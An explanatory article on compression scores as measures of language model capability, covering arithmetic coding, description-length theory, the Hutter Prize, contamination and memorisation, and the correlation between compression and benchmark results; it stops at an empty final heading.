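# Do compression scores resist gaming and data contamination as measures of language model capability?

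## What is a compression score, and what would it mean to game one?

A compression score is the number of bits it would take to store a text, without losing any of it, using a language model's predictions. Fewer bits mean a better score. A language model is a program that predicts text, and better predictions make the file shorter because anyone who decompresses it uses a copy of the same model and needs less information from the file. An evaluator computes the score by adding up how badly the model predicted each piece of the text. The text should be held out, meaning that developers kept it out of training so that it can serve as a test.

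Most published comparisons of language models instead use task benchmarks, which are sets of questions or problems with known answers. A compression score needs no answer key, and almost any new text can serve as the test, so some researchers expect it to resist cheating better than a benchmark does. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recommends compression scores partly because evaluators can easily swap in new text. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026), whose name reflects the same hope, scores models on recently published fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code.

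### From predictions to a file

Before a model can predict anything, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into units called tokens. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The full list of possible tokens is the model's vocabulary, which for Llama 2 and Chinchilla, two models from the early compression experiments, has 32,000 entries. At each position the model takes in the tokens so far and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, as Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, set out. If token *k* has logit $u_k$, its probability is

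$$p_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The probabilities are all above zero and add up to 1.

Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, uses these probabilities to encode the whole text as a single number between 0 and 1. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the tokens that could come first, giving each a stretch as wide as its probability. It keeps the stretch for the token that actually occurs, divides that stretch according to the model's next prediction, and repeats this until the text ends. It then writes a binary number that identifies the final interval to the file. Less likely tokens shrink the interval more, and a narrower interval takes more binary digits to identify.

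Suppose the text is "It is.", which is six bytes long, and the tokenizer cuts it into "It", " is" and the full stop. Suppose also that the model gives these tokens, each in its turn, the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. (A real model would give less convenient numbers.)

- "It" takes half of the starting interval, say the lower half, from 0 to 1/2.
- " is" takes a quarter of what remains, say the second quarter, from 1/8 to 1/4.
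- The full stop takes an eighth of that, say the last eighth, from 15/64 to 16/64.

The final interval is 1/64 wide, and the six binary digits 001111, which spell 15, pick it out exactly. The text costs 6 bits.

To get the text back, a decoder runs the same model. It finds that 15/64 lies in the lower half of the first interval, so the first token must be "It". It gives "It" to the model, obtains the same second prediction as the encoder did, and finds that 15/64 lies in the stretch for " is". The full stop follows in the same way. (The decoder also has to know where to stop, which takes a length or an end marker.)

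The cost of each token in this example is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability: 1 bit for 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, 3 bits for 1/8. The same holds for any text. Its code length, the number of bits needed to encode it with the model's probabilities, is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position *t* and *T* is the number of tokens. Real files come out very slightly longer. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, put the excess at no more than a bit or two for the whole file, plus a negligible amount for rounding. They work through the string "AIXI" with a toy model. The final interval is about 0.019 wide, which corresponds to 5.7 bits, and the actual code takes 7. For a text of thousands of words a bit or two is nothing, so the length of the file depends almost entirely on how good the predictions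 are, a point that *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) repeats for current models.

Evaluators rarely make the compressed file. They run the model over the text once and compute the file's length by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that occurred. Making a real file would mean running a large model token by token, once to encode and again to decode. Adler and Tang also point out that graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, and that one small mismatch between encoder and decoder can garble everything after it. Computing the length avoids these problems, but it also means that nobody has decompressed a file to check that the number belongs to a working code.

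### The scores and what they look like

Code length grows with the length of the text, so evaluators divide it by a measure of that length. The table gives the usual scores and their values for the six-byte example.

| Score | How to compute it | "It is." |
|---|---|---|
| Code length | sum of −log2 *p* over the tokens that occur | 6 bits |
| Log loss per token | code length ÷ number of tokens | 2 bits |
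| Bits per byte (BPB) | code length ÷ size of the original text in bytes | 1 |
| Compression rate | 100 × code length ÷ size of the original text in bits | 12.5% |
| Perplexity | 2 to the power of the log loss per token in bits | 4 |

Log loss is the code length treated as a prediction error. Machine-learning software usually computes it with natural logarithms, which gives a result in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Because a byte has 8 bits, the compression rate is bits per byte divided by 8, written as a percentage. Some researchers, including Huang and colleagues, divide by characters instead of bytes, which makes no difference for plain English text, where a character takes one byte.

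Perplexity depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Bits per byte removes the most obvious part of that dependence by dividing by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every model, though *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) disputes the common belief that this removes the dependence entirely.

Delétang and colleagues measured compression rates on enwik9, a file holding the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. The compression program gzip reached 32.3%, or about 2.6 bits per byte. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), reached 8.3%, or 0.66 bits per byte, even though it had to work in separate chunks of 2,048 bytes. Those figures leave out the size of the model, which is far larger than the file. Chinchilla's training data also included Wikipedia, so some of its advantage may be recall. In the July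 2026 round of *Uncheatable Eval*, on text collected for the purpose, the best of the 80 models that Tan and colleagues scored averaged 6.00% over 14 categories, or 0.48 bits per byte.

All 80 were base models. A base model is trained only to predict text, using a large and varied collection of it. Developers then usually put it through post-training, which turns it into an assistant that answers questions, a reasoner that works through problems or an agent that carries out tasks. The chatbots people use are post-trained models. Huang and colleagues limit their main comparison to base models because, in their view, a fine-tuned model predicts text in the form of a query and a response rather than arbitrary text, and so is no longer a general-purpose compressor. Tan and colleagues add that a compression rate does not measure the ability to follow instructions, which is much of what post-training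 provides. A compression score therefore primarily measures the base model from which developers make a product.

### Where the idea came from

Prediction and compression have been linked since the beginning of information theory. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and recorded only the letters the person got wrong. The person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. Shannon argued that the errors alone were enough to recover the passage, given an "identical twin" of the person who would make the same guesses at the same points. The twin does the job of the decoder in arithmetic coding. Shannon estimated from longer experiments that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for a reader who knows the preceding 100 letters. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964)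 proposed a general theory of prediction in which the prior probability of a sequence depends on the length of the programs that produce it, so finding short descriptions and predicting well become the same problem.

Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, later proposed the compression ratio on a standard text as a quantitative alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. He reasoned that completing "Roses are ___" seems to take the same knowledge of the world as answering "What are roses?". The best program he tried needed 1.86 bits per character on *Alice in Wonderland*, much worse than the human range. Marcus Hutter gave a more formal argument in 2000. As Mahoney (2009) summarises it in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, an agent in an unknown but computable world does best to assume that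 the world is running on the shortest program consistent with everything observed so far. Hutter later funded the Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia text, and in 2023 he, Delétang and other researchers applied the argument to large language models.

Models have since entered Shannon's range. The leading model in the *Uncheatable Eval* results compressed new English fiction to 9.17% of its original size, or 0.73 bits per byte, including the capitals and punctuation that Shannon had removed. The comparison is loose because the passages differ and the model can use far more than 100 letters of context. Still, few people would say that the machine intelligence Mahoney had in mind arrived when a program first got below 1.3 bits, and the theory doesn't imply such a threshold.

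### Contamination, gaming and Goodhart's law

Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. It distorts scores through memorisation, which means that a model stores particular training text rather than patterns that carry over to new text. If a model had memorised "It is." and gave each of the three tokens a probability of 0.99, the code length would drop from 6 bits to about 0.04, but the model would be no better at predicting any other sentence. Contamination can happen by accident, because developers train on vast collections of internet text that may already include a passage an evaluator picks from the internet. Text published after a model's training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data, is safer, but Tan and colleagues concede that a model may have seen an earlier copy of the same content.

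Gaming a score means improving it without improving the ability it stands for. The crudest way to game a compression score, which was obvious before language models were any good, is to store a copy of the file inside the decompressor. Mahoney noted that a programmer could shrink any known file to nothing this way. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* page similarly warns that in a test on held-out text, a contestant could hide the test set in the program, and that keeping the test set secret would leave a lasting doubt about whether it had leaked.

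Some cases on task benchmarks are subtler. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which DeepSeek's developers added multiple-choice questions to a model's training data. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, rose by more than 10 percentage points. Its score on TriviaQA, where it had to produce the answers itself, did not change. The model had apparently become better at multiple-choice exams without gaining knowledge, so its MMLU score would have misled anyone who read it as a measure of knowledge.

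Cases like this illustrate Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. The law is awkward to apply to compression scores because developers already optimise for log loss, the quantity that training a base model reduces. A compression score is the same quantity computed on other text. Lowering it by learning to predict new text better isn't gaming, because the score measures how well a model predicts text. Goodhart's law is a stronger reason to doubt the further claim that a model which predicts text better is also more capable.

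### Three ways to be misled

A low compression score can mislead if the test text leaked into the model's training data. The score is still an accurate count of the bits the model needs to encode that text, but the model may not compress unseen text equally well.

The score can also be computed incorrectly. A number of bits is a code length only if a decoder could rebuild the text from that many bits, which requires that the probabilities at each step add up to no more than 1 and depend only on the text so far. These conditions are easy to break by accident. Delétang and colleagues, for instance, could obtain only the 100 most likely tokens at each step from their largest models, and had to rescale those probabilities to add up to 1. A scoring program that gave three tokens a probability of 1/2 each would report one bit for whichever occurred, but a decoder could not distinguish three tokens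 with one bit. A program that let the model see a token before predicting it could report almost no bits. Evaluators may not notice such mistakes, because they compute the length without decompressing anything.

Finally, a score may fail to reflect ability even when the text is new and the computation is correct. Delétang and colleagues say that theory gives no strong guarantee that a model with a good compression rate will write well, because small errors can accumulate once a model continues from its own output. A model may also compress one kind of text well and little else. One of their small models, trained on the first tenth of enwik9, compressed the full file to 17.0% of its original size, far better than gzip, but more than doubled the size of a set of images. Chinchilla, also trained mainly on text, cut the same images to about half their size.

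Someone could game the score by training on the test text, exploiting a fault in the scoring program, or tuning a model to the kind of text on the test at the expense of everything else. Fresh text protects against a leak but not against a faulty scoring program, which will misreport scores on new text as readily as on old. Actually decompressing the file would expose the faulty program, but a model that had memorised the text would still pass. Neither precaution can establish that models that compress text into fewer bits are more capable. That requires comparing compression scores with what the models can do.

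## What does description-length theory guarantee?

Information theory gives two guarantees relevant to gaming. If the test text is new to a model, the model gets its best average score by assigning the true probabilities, and that average cannot fall below a floor that depends on the text. If the score also counts the bits needed to describe the model, memorising the text gains nothing. Most published compression scores leave out the model's size, so they are protected only when the test text is new.

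### Why exaggerated probabilities cost bits

Suppose that after certain opening words the next word is "the" three times in four and "a" once in four. A model that assigns these probabilities encodes "the" in 0.415 bits and "a" in 2 bits, an average of 0.811 bits. If it instead assigns 0.9 to "the" and 0.1 to "a", it encodes "the" in only 0.152 bits but "a" in 3.32, and the average rises to 0.944. If it assigns 1/2 to each word, it always uses 1 bit.

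The same happens with any text. Call the process that produces the text the source, and let *P* be its true probabilities and *Q* the model's. The expected code length is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[-\log_2 Q(x)\right] = H(P) + D(P \,\|\, Q)$$

where $H(P) = -\sum_x P(x) \log_2 P(x)$ is the entropy of the source and $D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra bits paid for using *Q* instead of *P*. To derive it, write $-\log_2 Q(x)$ as $-\log_2 P(x) + \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$ and take the average of each term. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when *Q* equals *P*.

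Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if only the true probabilities give the best expected score. Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If evaluators scored a model by the probability it gave to the word that occurred, the true probabilities in the example would score 0.625 on average and complete certainty about "the" would score 0.75, so a model could raise its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. Under log loss, a model that is certain of the wrong word receives an infinite loss.

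Entropy is the lower limit on average compressed length. A single text can compress to fewer bits by luck, but is very unlikely to fall far below the limit. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, prove this for *n* labels picked uniformly at random from *K* possibilities. With probability $1 - 2^{-\delta}$, no program shorter than $n \log_2 K - \delta - 1$ bits can produce the labels, provided the programming language was chosen beforehand. For 1,000 coin flips, the chance that some program shorter than 989 bits produces the sequence is less than one in a thousand. The proof is by counting, since there are far fewer short programs than sequences of flips.

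All of this assumes that the model has no advance knowledge of the text. If the model has stored the text, the lower bound on its score may be close to zero, because little about the text remains uncertain to it. Evaluators can't detect this by looking for scores below the entropy of English, because nobody knows that entropy. The Hutter Prize page uses Shannon's lower estimate of 0.6 bits per character to suggest that enwik9, a billion-byte Wikipedia file, might shrink to 75 MB, but adds that no interesting lower limit is provable. The guarantee also holds only for the source that the test text comes from.

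### Charging for the model

The obvious remedy for memorisation is to charge for whatever the model has stored. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K(x) = \min\{\, |p| : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here *U* is a fixed general-purpose computer and |*p*| is the length of program *p* in bits. Switching to another computer or programming language changes *K* by at most a constant that does not depend on *x*. The first thousand digits of π look random, but their complexity is low because a short program calculates them. No general method can compute *K*, so people can find shorter programs but generally can't know whether they have found the shortest.

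The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed and Peter Grünwald later set out in a standard textbook, replaces "all programs" with a set of models that people can actually search. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give its most common form, the two-part code:

$$L(x) = \min_{M} \left[\, L(M) - \log_2 P(x \mid M) \,\right]$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model *M*, and the second is the code length of the text under that model. A more complicated model lowers the total only if it saves more bits on the text than it adds to the description.

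Suppose an honest entry consists of a 20,000-bit program and 180,000 bits of encoded text, 200,000 bits in all. If a cheat moves half the encoded text into the program, the program grows to 110,000 bits and the file shrinks to 90,000. Moving all of it leaves an empty file and a 200,000-bit program, so the total is the same in every case. More generally, a model that has memorised *x* completely gives it a probability of 1, which reduces the second term to zero. But such a model amounts to a program for printing *x*, so its description cannot be shorter than *K*(*x*), apart from a small constant.

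This works only if bits in the model count as much as bits in the file. The Hutter Prize page considers a rule that counts the model's bits at half weight and explains that the memorising model would then win, because every bit moved into it would add only half as much to the total.

Neural networks can reach 100% accuracy on their training images even when the labels are random, so memorisation looks like success if training accuracy is the only measure. Blier and Ollivier trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with fake labels and a method that includes the information in the weights in the total description length. The total settled at the length given by random guessing, and the weights ended up containing no information about the labels.

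Real networks pose a practical problem for the two-part code because their weights take so many bits to store. CIFAR10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and listing the labels without any model takes 166,000 bits. A network with a million parameters, stored at 32 bits each, takes 32 million bits. Even after aggressive compression of the weights, the networks in Blier and Ollivier's comparison needed more than 14 million bits. The two-part code is therefore far longer than a plain list of the labels, even when the network classifies 93% of new photographs correctly.

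### Learning while encoding

The prequential code avoids sending the weights. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed the approach in 1984. Sender and receiver begin with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first piece of data with that model, the receiver decodes it, and both train on it in exactly the same way. They then use the updated model for the next piece, and so on to the end. If $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the weights after training on the first *i* − 1 pieces, the code length is

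$$L_{\text{preq}}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Suppose a coin comes up heads eight times in a row. The model is a rule that, after *h* heads in *n* flips, predicts heads with probability (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Its successive predictions are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 8/9. Their product is 1/9, so encoding the eight flips takes 3.17 bits, compared with 8 bits under a fair-coin model. After the eighth flip, the rule gives heads a probability of 9/10. Using that probability for all eight flips would have taken only 1.22 bits. The rule takes 1.95 bits more because it had to learn from the flips that the coin favours heads.

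Memorising does not help here, because the model has to predict each piece before training on it, and stored examples don't improve that prediction unless the model has found a pattern in them. With this code, Blier and Ollivier compressed the CIFAR10 labels from 166,000 bits to 45,300, using a network that reached 93% accuracy on new images, and the MNIST labels from 199,000 bits to 4,100. A description that uses a network with millions of parameters can therefore be very short, provided the network can learn those parameters from the data.

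Regret is the prequential code length minus the final model's code length on the same data, which is 1.95 bits in the coin example. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it as the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss, and uses it to estimate how much information the finished model contains. Finzi and colleagues consider this useful but not rigorous, since it subtracts one upper estimate from another. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) have since proved a version of the claim in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. For networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, expected regret is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights, which in turn limits how much worse the network can do on new data. In their experiments on two sets of labelled photographs, regret and generalisation error had a correlation above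 0.9. This is good evidence that description length tracks generalisation in image classifiers, but the experiments did not test language models.

### The Hutter Prize

The Hutter Prize scores entries by full description length. It began in 2006 with a 100 MB extract from Wikipedia, and in 2020 Marcus Hutter increased the file size and prize fund tenfold, to the 1 GB enwik9 and €500,000. An entrant submits a compression program that turns enwik9 into a self-extracting archive, a single file that recreates enwik9 exactly when run. The score is the size of the compression program plus the archive, which includes the decompressor, so a program that contained enwik9 and printed it would score about 1 GB.

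An entry that reduces the record from *L* bytes to *S* earns €500,000 × (*L* − *S*)/*L* if the improvement is at least 1%. The programs may use 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space but no graphics processor. The time limit depends on the speed of the machine and is about 49 hours on one core of the prize's Intel test computer. Programs may not use outside files, networks or dictionaries. Entrants must publish their source code, and the public has at least 30 days to examine an entry before Hutter pays.

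The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page lists Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll's September 2024 entry as the record, at 110,793,128 bytes, or 0.89 bits per byte. Bowery (2024), in *Begin 30 Day Comment Period On Kaido Orav's fx2-cmix*, divides this total into 441,463 bytes for the compression program and 110,351,665 for the archive. The eight awards listed up to that point total €37,895. Entrants use pre-trained weights sparingly because the weights count toward the total size. The 2026 entry *cmix-obias* contains 23,002 bytes of them, which must shrink the rest of the entry by more than that to improve the score.

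The rules allow entrants to tune their programs to enwik9, even if the programs fail on every other file. Hutter defends this by arguing that the big gains will come from programs that learn regularities from the text, and that such programs will compress other text too. Description length cannot guarantee that. It counts the size of a trick specific to enwik9 towards the total, but a short trick can still be useless elsewhere. Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge*, guarded against this by limiting the decompressor to 1 MB and keeping eight of the sixteen test files hidden until the final evaluation.

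### The price of a large model

The essayist Gwern admires the logic of the prize but argues in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (2026) that it has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI, because it excludes the large models that drive progress. Suppose one model is a terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits on every byte of text. The extra terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so the larger model breaks even only after 8 × 10¹⁴ bytes (800 TB) of text, 800,000 times the size of enwik9. On enwik9 itself, the same improvement in prediction would save only 1.25 MB, so the model would have to achieve it without growing by more than that.

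In response to the complaint about size, Hutter suggests that large networks may only look better because they have already seen the test text, and that a network that learns while it compresses does not have to include its trained weights. *tufazip* (He, 2026) works almost exactly this way, compressing enwik9 to 105,388,353 bytes with a network of 163 million parameters. The only weights counted in that total are those of a small starting model, which was trained beforehand and compressed to 4.33 MB. The network learns the rest from enwik9 as it compresses, and the decompressor repeats that learning. Stored at two bytes per parameter, the final weights would take up 326 MB, about three times the size of the whole entry.

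*One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that tufazip needs two Nvidia B200 graphics processors and about a week to compress the file, and about another week to restore it. That rules it out for the Hutter Prize. Downing entered it in the related Large Text Compression Benchmark, which has no limit on time, memory or disk space (Mahoney, 2006, *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark*). He adds that a dozen compressors that combine neural networks with other methods can beat its score.

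Gwern's arithmetic therefore applies to stored weights, not to large networks in general. It still excludes today's leading models, which learned most of what they know from text outside enwik9. Under a full description length, their developers could get credit for that knowledge only by including either the weights or the text used to train them.

Gwern proposes dropping the charge for size and testing models on text that does not exist yet. Entrants would submit a frozen model, and the organisers would run it with a fixed amount of computing power on the following month's edits to Wikipedia. Every entrant would also see the current champion's prediction before making its own. The score would be the number of new bits:

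$$\text{new bits} = L_{\text{champion}}(x_{\text{future}}) - L_{\text{entrant}}(x_{\text{future}})$$

An entrant that copied the champion would score zero, as would a larger model that reproduced the champion's predictions. To score above zero, a model has to correct errors the champion still makes.

The proposal gives up the protection against memorisation and relies on new text instead. That seems reasonable, since a model cannot memorise edits that have not yet been written, though editors do sometimes paste in older material. One of Gwern's optional additions, a small bonus for models that correctly predict rare bits all their rivals missed, is less safe. Log loss plus such a bonus would generally no longer be strictly proper, and an entrant might improve its score by overstating the probabilities of unlikely outcomes.

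### What a held-out score leaves out

An ordinary compression score counts only the second part of the two-part code, $-\log_2 P(x \mid M)$, and leaves out the model's length, *L*(*M*). By this measure, Chinchilla compressed enwik9 to 8.3% of its original size. Its 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB at two bytes each, and counting them would raise the figure to about 14,008%. Delétang and colleagues found that when they included the parameters, increasing model size improved compression only up to a point that depended on the size of the dataset, then made it worse. Tsai (2026) reports an adjusted rate of around 18% for a language model on enwik9, which is better than gzip but well behind the Hutter Prize record.

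It is reasonable to leave the model's size out of the score, because someone choosing a model wants to know how well it predicts, and on a test text of a few megabytes the size of the weights would outweigh every other difference. But a 140 GB model has ample room to store a text of that size, so a score that ignores the weights no longer guarantees against memorisation. The guarantee about honest probabilities still holds, provided the model has not seen the text. Some competitions partly account for model size by limiting it, as Parameter Golf does with its 16 MB cap.

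### Do training losses make a test set unnecessary?

Training a language model already looks much like prequential coding. The training program computes the model's log loss on a batch of text, which is its code length per token, and only then adjusts the weights. According to an argument associated with the machine-learning researcher Jack Rae, the sum of the losses over the whole training run, plus the length of the training program, is the size to which the model has compressed its training data. The program is short, nobody has to send the weights, and the model is scored on each piece of text before it has seen it. On this view, the sum needs no separate test set and is immune to memorisation, however large the network.

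The argument is correct for a model that starts from random weights and is trained on each text once. The receiver can recreate those starting weights from a short seed. Even heavy tuning adds little to the description length, because specifying one of 1,000 training set-ups takes only about 10 bits. If training repeats a text, the sum should include only the losses from the first pass.

The guarantee fails if the starting weights were already trained on the data. In the coin example, suppose the rule starts as though it had already counted 1,000 heads. It then predicts the eight heads almost perfectly, and encoding them takes about 0.01 bits in total. A reader can't tell from that total that the rule was fitted to the coin beforehand. Yang and colleagues list the starting weights among the things that sender and receiver must share before any message is sent. A full description length has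 to count them, as He counted the 4.33 MB in tufazip. Otherwise, a developer could resume training from a model already trained on the corpus, add up only the new losses, and report very strong compression even if the model learned nothing in the new run.

A sum of training losses is also hard to compare between developers, because each trains on different text and repetitive text gives a lower sum. For a fair comparison, they would all have to train from scratch on the same text, which would then serve as a test set.

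The sum also includes the model's early mistakes, although users use only the finished model. In one of Blier and Ollivier's CIFAR10 runs, the network predicted labels better than chance after 1,000 images, but its total loss did not fall below the total for guessing until 5,000. Subtracting the finished model's losses from the sum isolates what the model learned, but using its losses on the training data can mislead if it has overfitted. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) subtracts its loss on test data instead, which again requires a clean test set.

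### Learners with limited computation

Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on how long a program runs. In an extreme example from the Hutter Prize page, a program of perhaps a few kilobytes could produce enwik9 by simulating the universe and finding the file in it, if the universe is computable from simple initial conditions. No real model could use such a description.

Finzi and colleagues therefore consider only programs that can assign probabilities and generate samples within a time limit *T*. Among these they choose the program *P*\* that minimises the expected two-part code for data *X*:

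$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 P(X)\right] \,\right\}$$

The length of *P*\* is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract. The expected code length under *P*\* is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that learner.

The time limit can greatly increase the smallest size to which data can be compressed. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator turns a short secret key into a long string of digits, whose entropy is only the length of the key. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any learner with a practical amount of computing, the string's time-bounded entropy is nearly its full length and its epiplexity is close to zero. A poor compression score on such data is not evidence about a model's capability, because no feasible model could do better.

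They also trained language models to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to simple rules. The models quickly learned everything about rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, but made no progress on rule 30, whose output looks random. On rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, the loss kept falling as training continued, and the epiplexity was high.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity either from the area under the loss curve or by what they call requential coding. In requential coding, a student model trains on text generated by a teacher model, and the researchers count the bits needed to correct the student's predictions at each step. This gives a valid description of the student but takes 2 to 10 times as long as using the area under the curve. The area method usually gives an estimate several times larger, though the two methods mostly rank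 datasets in the same order. Epiplexity measures what a dataset can teach rather than how good a particular model is, and the researchers stress that it does not guarantee success on any given task.

Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the final position first. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict, so the loss was higher, but given enough computing power the models extracted more structure from it. The researchers report that rearranging data this way can also improve performance on tasks unlike the training data, despite the higher training loss.

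## Do models that compress better also do better on tasks?

Existing base models that need fewer bits to encode new text usually do better on task benchmarks. Researchers report correlations of around −0.9 between code length and benchmark scores (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, and 0 would be none). Part of this correlation arises because large models do better than small ones at both compression and tasks. It also seems to hold among models of similar size, though the evidence for that is more limited. Developers built few of these models to score well on compression tests, so we can't tell from the correlation what would happen if they tried to.

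### Results across existing models

The best-known evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who in 2024 compared 31 base models on 12 benchmarks. Nineteen were general-purpose models with 6 to 72 billion parameters, and the other twelve specialised in code or mathematics. For each of three areas of ability, the researchers paired recent text with suitable benchmarks:

- 131 million characters of web pages with five tests of knowledge and common sense
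- 98 million characters of mostly Python code with three programming tests
- 101 million characters of mathematics papers with four mathematics tests

They gave every model the same limit of 1,900 tokens of context, so that models able to read further back gained no advantage.

The correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.935 for knowledge and common sense, −0.937 for code and −0.953 for mathematics. Averaged over all three areas, the correlation for the 19 general-purpose models was −0.931, and a straight-line fit predicted a model's benchmark average with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. Single benchmarks are noisier, but their correlations were still between −0.88 and −0.95.

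An error of a few points matters little when comparing a 7-billion-parameter model with one ten times larger, but it can reverse the order of two models with similar scores. Llama-2-13B compressed the web pages to 0.581 bits per character and Alibaba's Qwen-14B compressed them to 0.620. A straight line fitted to all 19 models predicts from that gap that Llama would score about five points higher on the knowledge benchmarks, but Qwen scored 56.1 and Llama 55.7.

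The correlation also depends on how well the compressed text suits the task. When Huang and colleagues compared scores on mathematics benchmarks with compression of ordinary web pages, the correlation weakened to −0.623, and between knowledge benchmarks and compression of Python code it was −0.826. They also tested a mixed task, in which models solved mathematics problems by writing short programs. Scores on this task had a correlation of −0.731 with compression of Python alone, −0.787 with compression of mathematics papers alone, and −0.929 with compression of the two together.

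Tan and colleagues found a similar link among newer models in September 2026. They gave their 80 base models the 14,042 multiple-choice questions of MMLU without worked examples (zero-shot) and took the most probable of the letters A to D as each model's answer. They then compared accuracy with compression of new technical text (five categories of scientific papers and four of code). The Spearman correlation, which compares the models' rankings rather than their scores, was −0.884. It was nearly the same, −0.871, when they included fiction, news and the other remaining categories.

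The 95% confidence interval for the main figure runs from −0.942 to −0.783. The researchers calculated it by resampling the models 10,000 times, which treats each as independent. But 17 of the 80 are Qwen models, and models from one developer tend to resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

### A curve for code models

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the earlier programming comparison with newer, more advanced models and at first found no clear correlation between compression and benchmark scores. They attributed much of this to the benchmarks. A base model may fail a problem it could have solved because it formats its program in a way the grading software cannot read, or writes a placeholder such as "TODO" instead of code. Other models had instruction-style examples in their pretraining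 data, which inflated their scores.

To compare the models fairly, the researchers gave each one a short extra round of training, which they call format annealing, to teach them all the same answer format. The 4,995 training examples came from sources the models had probably already seen, so that the training would add as little knowledge as possible. Training stopped when no more than 1% of a model's answers to a set of programming problems were empty. For one small model, StarCoder2-3B, the number of empty answers fell from 136 to 1.

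The compression test used GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024. Xuyang and colleagues chose those dates to fall after the models' training data ended, and they also removed near-duplicate files, since new repositories often contain old code. That left 17.2 million characters in nine languages, 41% of them Python. On the task side, they combined benchmarks for writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code into one score, *C*. After annealing, the results fitted

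$$\log C = a - b \times \text{bits per character}$$

with a correlation of −0.956 and constants *a* and *b* taken from the data. On such a curve, each equal saving in bits multiplies the task score by the same factor. If saving 0.05 bits per character raised a score from 20 to 24, saving another 0.05 would raise it to 28.8. Small differences in compression therefore matter more among the best models. The researchers suggest that the earlier straight line was a short stretch of this curve. The curve itself must flatten somewhere, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems.

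The direction of the relationship is more certain than its exact shape. Xuyang and colleagues report a typical error of 0.057 for the curve and 0.115 for a straight line, but these are not directly comparable because the first is an error in the logarithm of the score and the second is an error in the score itself. They also chose the logarithm after comparing the two fits. The relationship was looser for single tasks, especially code repair, and for the database language SQL. It did not hold at all on McEval, a benchmark covering many programming languages, where some models filled their answers with repetition and stray characters, and a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenCoder model beat the 8-billion-parameter version.

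Preparing every model the same way before testing helps with other benchmarks too. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), researchers fine-tuned 61 models on the same task material before giving them each of 24 benchmarks. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.51 to 0.74. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 87% of the time instead of 76%. Perplexity rankings also came closer to task rankings. At least some of the scatter in comparisons like Huang's therefore comes from the benchmarks.

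### Training runs on a single corpus

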